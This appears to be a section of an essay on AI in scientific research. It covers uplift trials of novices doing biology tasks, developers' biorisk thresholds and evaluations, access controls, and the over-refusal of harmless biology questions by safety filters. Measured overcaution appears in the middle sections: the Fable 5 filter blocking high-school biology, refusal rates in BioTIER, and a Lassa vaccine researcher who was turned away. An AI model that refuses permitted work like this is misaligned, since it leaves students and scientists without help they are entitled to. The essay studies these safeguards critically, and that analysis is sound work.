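| Proposing new uses for drugs | Google's co-scientist, two of three drug types for liver fibrosis | FutureHouse's Robin, a candidate for a form of blindness |

Zhang's group started with the part of a CRISPR protein that holds its RNA guide and looked for similar shapes elsewhere, according to MIT News. Biohub's *AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly* reports that a doctoral student, Kyle Swanson, led the Virtual Lab study. The table can't show which team did best, because the teams had different targets, models, budgets and deadlines. But researchers with good tools can clearly do the same kind of work as the developers.

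The developers' cases show that a directed programme can succeed, but like AlphaFold they are weak evidence of how often such programmes succeed. Anthropic describes the enzyme search as one of its first research programmes, and companies have more reason to announce programmes that work. Researchers also choose which results to publish, so the table has the same bias on both sides.

A fair comparison would give two groups the same model, computing and laboratory time, and let a company choose the problems for one group and outside scientists choose them for the other. The US Department of Energy could get close to this because it already allots supercomputer time in both ways. Its INCITE programme gives about 60% of the time on the largest machines to the best proposals from researchers anywhere, while another programme, ALCC, favours the department's own priorities. Within each programme,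 economists could compare projects that narrowly won time with projects that narrowly missed it. These comparisons would estimate how much an extra hour of computing achieves when scientists choose the topic and when the department does. If the department allotted access to AI models in the same way, it could make the same comparison for them within a few years.

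## Tests of dual-use risk and the controls built on them

Widening access to AI also gives access to the few people who would use it to cause harm. Among the sciences, biology causes the most concern because a pathogen can spread in days, while a new vaccine takes months. A company could create this risk by releasing either a general model that explains laboratory methods to anyone who asks or a biological design tool, which only predicts or designs molecules or genetic sequences.

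### Help with many steps or with one

General models such as chatbots can help many people find papers, plan the work, choose materials and find out why an experiment failed. A design tool does a single job and helps fewer people, because only a trained person can give it sensible input or use its output.

Suppose a project has n steps, and p<sub>i</sub> is the chance of completing step i after completing the earlier ones. The chance of finishing is

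$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

In an example with invented numbers, a novice who has a 50% chance of completing each of five steps finishes all five about 3% of the time. A general model that raises her chance at every step to 60% raises her chance of finishing to almost 8%. A design tool that makes one step certain and leaves the others unchanged raises it to about 6%. Modest help with every step can therefore matter more than complete help with one. But if she can't do one of the steps at all, her chance of finishing stays at zero however much help she gets with the rest. An expert who is stuck only on the design may gain far more from the tool.

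Epoch AI looked at 375 biological AI models and found safeguards on about 3% of them. That figure overstates the problem, because some models, such as one that predicts how well an enzyme tolerates heat, hardly need any. A better guide is the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), in which RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in the category of greatest concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so nobody can withdraw them.

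General models and specialised biological systems are also becoming harder to separate. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had made better predictions than specialised protein models in a test on one step in designing gene therapies, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. This is an exception, since specialised systems usually do better with biological data. Mythos 5 could also choose and run protein design tools without human help. People had needed training to use these tools, which limited who could use them, and an agent like this removes some of that need.

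### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

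The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though they used a harmless virus that is common in gene therapy. They received some training in safety and in using chatbots, but none in biology. For each task, they received a goal and an inventory that included useless materials, and they had to work out the rest themselves.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, too few to rule out an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%, the study would have had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

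Their more sensitive measures suggest a modest benefit. At 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group got that far. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

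The chat records help explain why the effect was small. Participants got usable instructions for growing cells, but for another task the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners had no way to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. That makes sense for skills such as keeping a culture sterile, which are easier to learn from video than from text.

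The newest models in the trial are now more than a year old. Later ones probably make fewer mistakes with sequences, and agents can check the sequences with software, so the trial may understate what AI now adds at that stage. Progress in AI has done less to make living cells easier to handle. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But they gave participants a laboratory and supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Repeating the trial with current models would be far more useful than trying to adjust the old figures.

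### Larger effects at a desk

On computer-based tasks, the gain is much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but this comparison favours the novices, who had plenty of time while the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices sometimes ignored or spoiled good answers.

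Biologists work both at desks and in laboratories, so neither ratio measures the whole risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both studies, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this, but nearly all their participants were beginners.

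If the review is right, restricting access is difficult because the same training makes a person both a productive user and a worrying one. A chemist moving into biology could gain a lot from a general model, and so could a would-be attacker with the same degree.

Developers also run small trials before a release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which 20 novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either the new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Comparing two models is a sensible way to measure marginal risk. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and one outlier strongly affected the results. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but a comparison of two models in 20 people is too weak to show that.

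### Anthropic's two thresholds

Companies can't wait for perfect trials, so they set thresholds in advance and judge each new model against them. Anthropic uses two such thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

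Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not the higher CB-2 threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. In November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump.

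Other developers have similar systems. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro reached an alert level below the company's main threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would help novices to make a biological weapon. This is a much lower standard of evidence than showing that a model does help them. It is a reasonable standard for a possible catastrophe, but it means that the safeguards do not prove that a model is dangerous.

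Anthropic adds protections before a model reaches CB-2, so the thresholds alone don't determine which controls apply. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which obstacles a model removes. A more basic problem is that the same company writes the threshold, runs the tests and sells the model. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls for third-party evaluations and independent risk assessments. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat measurements of what it can do, but they can't easily check the company's judgement about what those measurements mean.

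### Four kinds of control

| Control | What it covers | Who bears most of the cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving data out of training | Open and hosted models | Researchers who study what the developer left out | The developer, before training |
| Filters | Hosted models | Anyone whose question resembles a dangerous one | The developer, who can change them at any time |
| Vetted access | Hosted models | Researchers without a recognised institution | The developer, sometimes with a government |
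| Screening of DNA orders | Any design that needs made-to-order DNA | Buyers, through checks and delays | DNA suppliers, partly under government rules |

Leaving dangerous data out of training suits open-weight models because it doesn't depend on monitoring users. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Evo 2 does poorly on those viruses, as intended, but this also makes it less useful to researchers working on a vaccine or a crop disease. The developers kept viruses that infect bacteria, so the model can still help scientists who want to use those viruses against infections. EvolutionaryScale, which built ESM3, left viruses and a list of dangerous toxins out of the small version it released openly, and offered larger versions through a hosted service.

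This control is crude but predictable. A scientist can check what the developer removed and choose another tool before starting a project, whereas a filter might block her halfway through.

DNA screening happens later, when a digital design has to be made into a physical object. Suppliers compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms, and check the customer if they find a match. This applies whether the design came from a chatbot, a specialised system or a textbook, and most scientists never notice it. It is probably the least burdensome of the four for science as a whole. It also leaves people free to ask questions, which matters if the main worry is that companies will decide what scientists may study.

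Robotic laboratories need a similar check, since an agent may be able to start an experiment by itself. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) calls for explicit limits on what such agents may do, records that others can audit, and points where a person must approve the next step.

### Filters and the biology they block

A filter on a hosted model is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier will stop more innocent people than dangerous ones. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 101 of every 10,000 requests, and about 100 of those will be harmless.

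Anthropic used a much broader filter than that for Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that it put on general release in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology blocked rather than hold it back for weeks or months while it made the filter more precise. Blocked questions went to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so biologists still got answers to most of their questions, but not from Fable 5.

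Anthropic reported at the launch that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of the safeguards, but some subjects triggered them far more often than others. An unofficial test by seconds0 put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 that month, and the filter blocked 43. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology could be chance, but the difference between biology and mathematics is too large for that. According to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards were too strict.

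In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Students, doctors and people trying to understand a blood test gained most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic admitted that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". It gave the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying snake venom. A classifier can't determine from a request to isolate the harmful part of a venom whether the person asking wants to make a medicine.

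BioTIER measures how often models across the industry refuse harmless biology questions. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions, of which 144 were about harmless biology or general facts close to a risky subject. Most of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested answered more than 98% of these 144. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76%, refusing about 34, and Claude Opus 4.7 did little better. Most of the refused questions were close to dangerous material, so the refusals affect virologists, who regularly work near that boundary, more than ecologists.

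Safeguards can become stricter without blocking many more harmless questions. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro became far more likely to refuse the risky questions in BioTIER, while its handling of the harmless ones barely changed. Google appears to have changed its safeguards during that period. Over-refusal therefore seems to be at least partly an engineering problem that better classifiers can reduce, although they won't resolve questions whose answers are equally useful for making a vaccine or a weapon.

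Documented cases of blocked research are harder to find than test scores. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* is a researcher's account of one. The Nigerian government had asked scientists to develop vaccines against Lassa fever, which was resurging there, and the researcher wanted help choosing parts of the virus for a vaccine. ChatGPT and Claude treated some of the work as sensitive and limited their answers. A chatbot from another company helped, and the laboratory is now ready to test the design. The post doesn't give the exact requests, so outsiders can't judge whether the refusals were mistakes. It does make a good point about who is harmed by such caution, since Lassa fever mainly affects West Africa and the companies that set these filters are in California. A strict filter also protects the public less when other companies' models will answer the same questions.

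### Vetted access

The usual remedy for over-refusal is to give known researchers wider access. BioTIER sorts biology into three groups. It recommends that models answer questions about ordinary biology for everyone, answer questions about dual-use research for verified scientists, and refuse nearly everyone on a very small set of the most dangerous subjects.

Anthropic's present arrangement is similar. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, with its safeguards, while vetted organisations can use Mythos. Life scientists apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program, which also offers other Claude models with looser biology filters. OpenAI's scheme is for institutions that already have service agreements with the company, which reviews their biosafety and security before approving them. OpenAI's *Life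 Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

Researchers in most sciences lose almost nothing from the division. On a test of agents doing scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards. Nearly all the loss is in a few fields, such as virology, which makes vetting worthwhile because a company has far fewer researchers in those fields to check than it has customers.

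But vetting favours people whose institutions and past work are easy to check. A large university has a biosafety office and lawyers who can sign an agreement. The Lassa researcher's laboratory may have neither, and a newcomer from another field has no record of work to show. In the mouse study, the extra research after DuPont relaxed its terms came mostly from newcomers, so a scheme that admits only established groups may lose more research than one would expect from the small number of applicants it rejects.

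Vetted users also give up some privacy. Anthropic keeps their conversations with Mythos for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It says that it won't train models on them and that it logs every time a person looks at them. A laboratory with an unpublished finding has to weigh this, as Mestre's team in Copenhagen might have, but in this case it must accept the monitoring to get the tool.

Anthropic's scientists designed proteins with Mythos 5 while Fable's filter was sending customers' questions about molecular design to a weaker model. Blocking biology drove away paying customers, and Anthropic has opened its vetted programme to outside researchers, which suggests that the safety concern is not a pretext. DeepMind was also suspected of using safety as a pretext when it cited biosecurity as one reason for restricting AlphaFold 3. When a company competes with the scientists it restricts,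 someone else needs to confirm that the restriction is necessary.

### Structured access and its critics

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) makes the general case for hosted models with graded permissions. Users of a hosted service get only the outputs, so its owner can allow useful requests, block harmful ones, watch for new kinds of misuse and change the rules as it learns. Shevlane offered this as a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it inside the company. Its great advantage for science is wider release. Without filters, Anthropic would probably have kept Fable 5 from physicists and historians too.

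*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues that if a few companies control the strongest models, they decide which uses are acceptable for everyone. Open weights spread that power and let outsiders study a model's faults. Kapoor and colleagues also asked critics to show that open models add to the risk from the internet and other existing sources, and found that most studies of misuse had not shown this. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that concentrating control of AI makes society more fragile, because it creates single points of failure and leaves defenders without tools they need.

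The point about evidence was fair in 2024 but is less so now, because both Hong's trial and Zhang's used people with internet access as the comparison, as Kapoor and colleagues had asked. The measured help from AI was large on desk-based tasks but small and uncertain in laboratory work, so the results do not fully support either side.

Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere used protein design tools to find a gap in the software that screens DNA orders, and worked with suppliers to fix it before publishing their results in 2025. The gap might have stayed open for longer if only a few companies had owned such tools, which supports the argument that wider access helps defence. But the researchers did not publish the sensitive data. They left it with a nonprofit organisation that checks who is asking for it, which is a form of structured access.

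The case for restricting access depends largely on how quickly a defence can follow an attack. A software company can sometimes repair a fault within days, so giving everyone a tool that finds faults may help defenders more than attackers. Vaccines take months to develop and longer to distribute. That makes caution more sensible in biology, at least for the small set of subjects at the top of BioTIER's scale, but it is a poor reason to block school biology.

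Shevlane's proposal also doesn't require the company to decide who gets access. A public body or a group of universities could do that while the company runs the service. Many universities already have committees that approve experiments with pathogens. A developer could accept a committee's approval of a project, so the scientist would not have to convince the company separately that her work is legitimate.

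### Governments and the final say

In June 2026 the US government took a more direct part in these decisions. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive of the models' safety documentation, recorded the suspension at the time. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is nonetheless a licensing system in practice. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which supports that reading.

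The controls lasted until 1 July. DIGIT reports that Anthropic then prepared to restore Fable 5 around the world. Mythos 5 came back first for a set of American organisations, with the government's approval. A research group that had built an agent around Fable 5 lost access to the model for 19 days without warning. It could have switched to another company's model, but would have had to test its methods again. A group running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept its access throughout.

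Unlike a company, a government can apply a single standard to every developer, so none is at a disadvantage for being more careful than its rivals. It can also use secret intelligence about real threats, which no company has in full. But an export control is a blunt way to manage scientific risk. The control on Fable 5 took the model away from mathematicians as well as virologists, although the model's own filter was already blocking almost all biology.

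A researcher with a subscription still has the final say about what to ask in most areas of science, but not in dual-use biology. There, the developer decides which questions its filter catches and which institutions pass its checks, and the US government can remove the model altogether. A research programme run by the developer avoids some of these controls, because the company's own scientists need no outside approval to use its internal model, but even fewer people are then in a position to object to what they do with it.

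Scientists could reasonably ask for published criteria, a deadline for decisions on vetted access, and a way to appeal to someone who doesn't work for the developer. None of these would require a company to answer dangerous questions. They would help most in countries whose governments have no influence over American companies or export rules. Nigeria's government, for example, can ask its scientists for a Lassa vaccine but has no say in whether Claude will help them design it.
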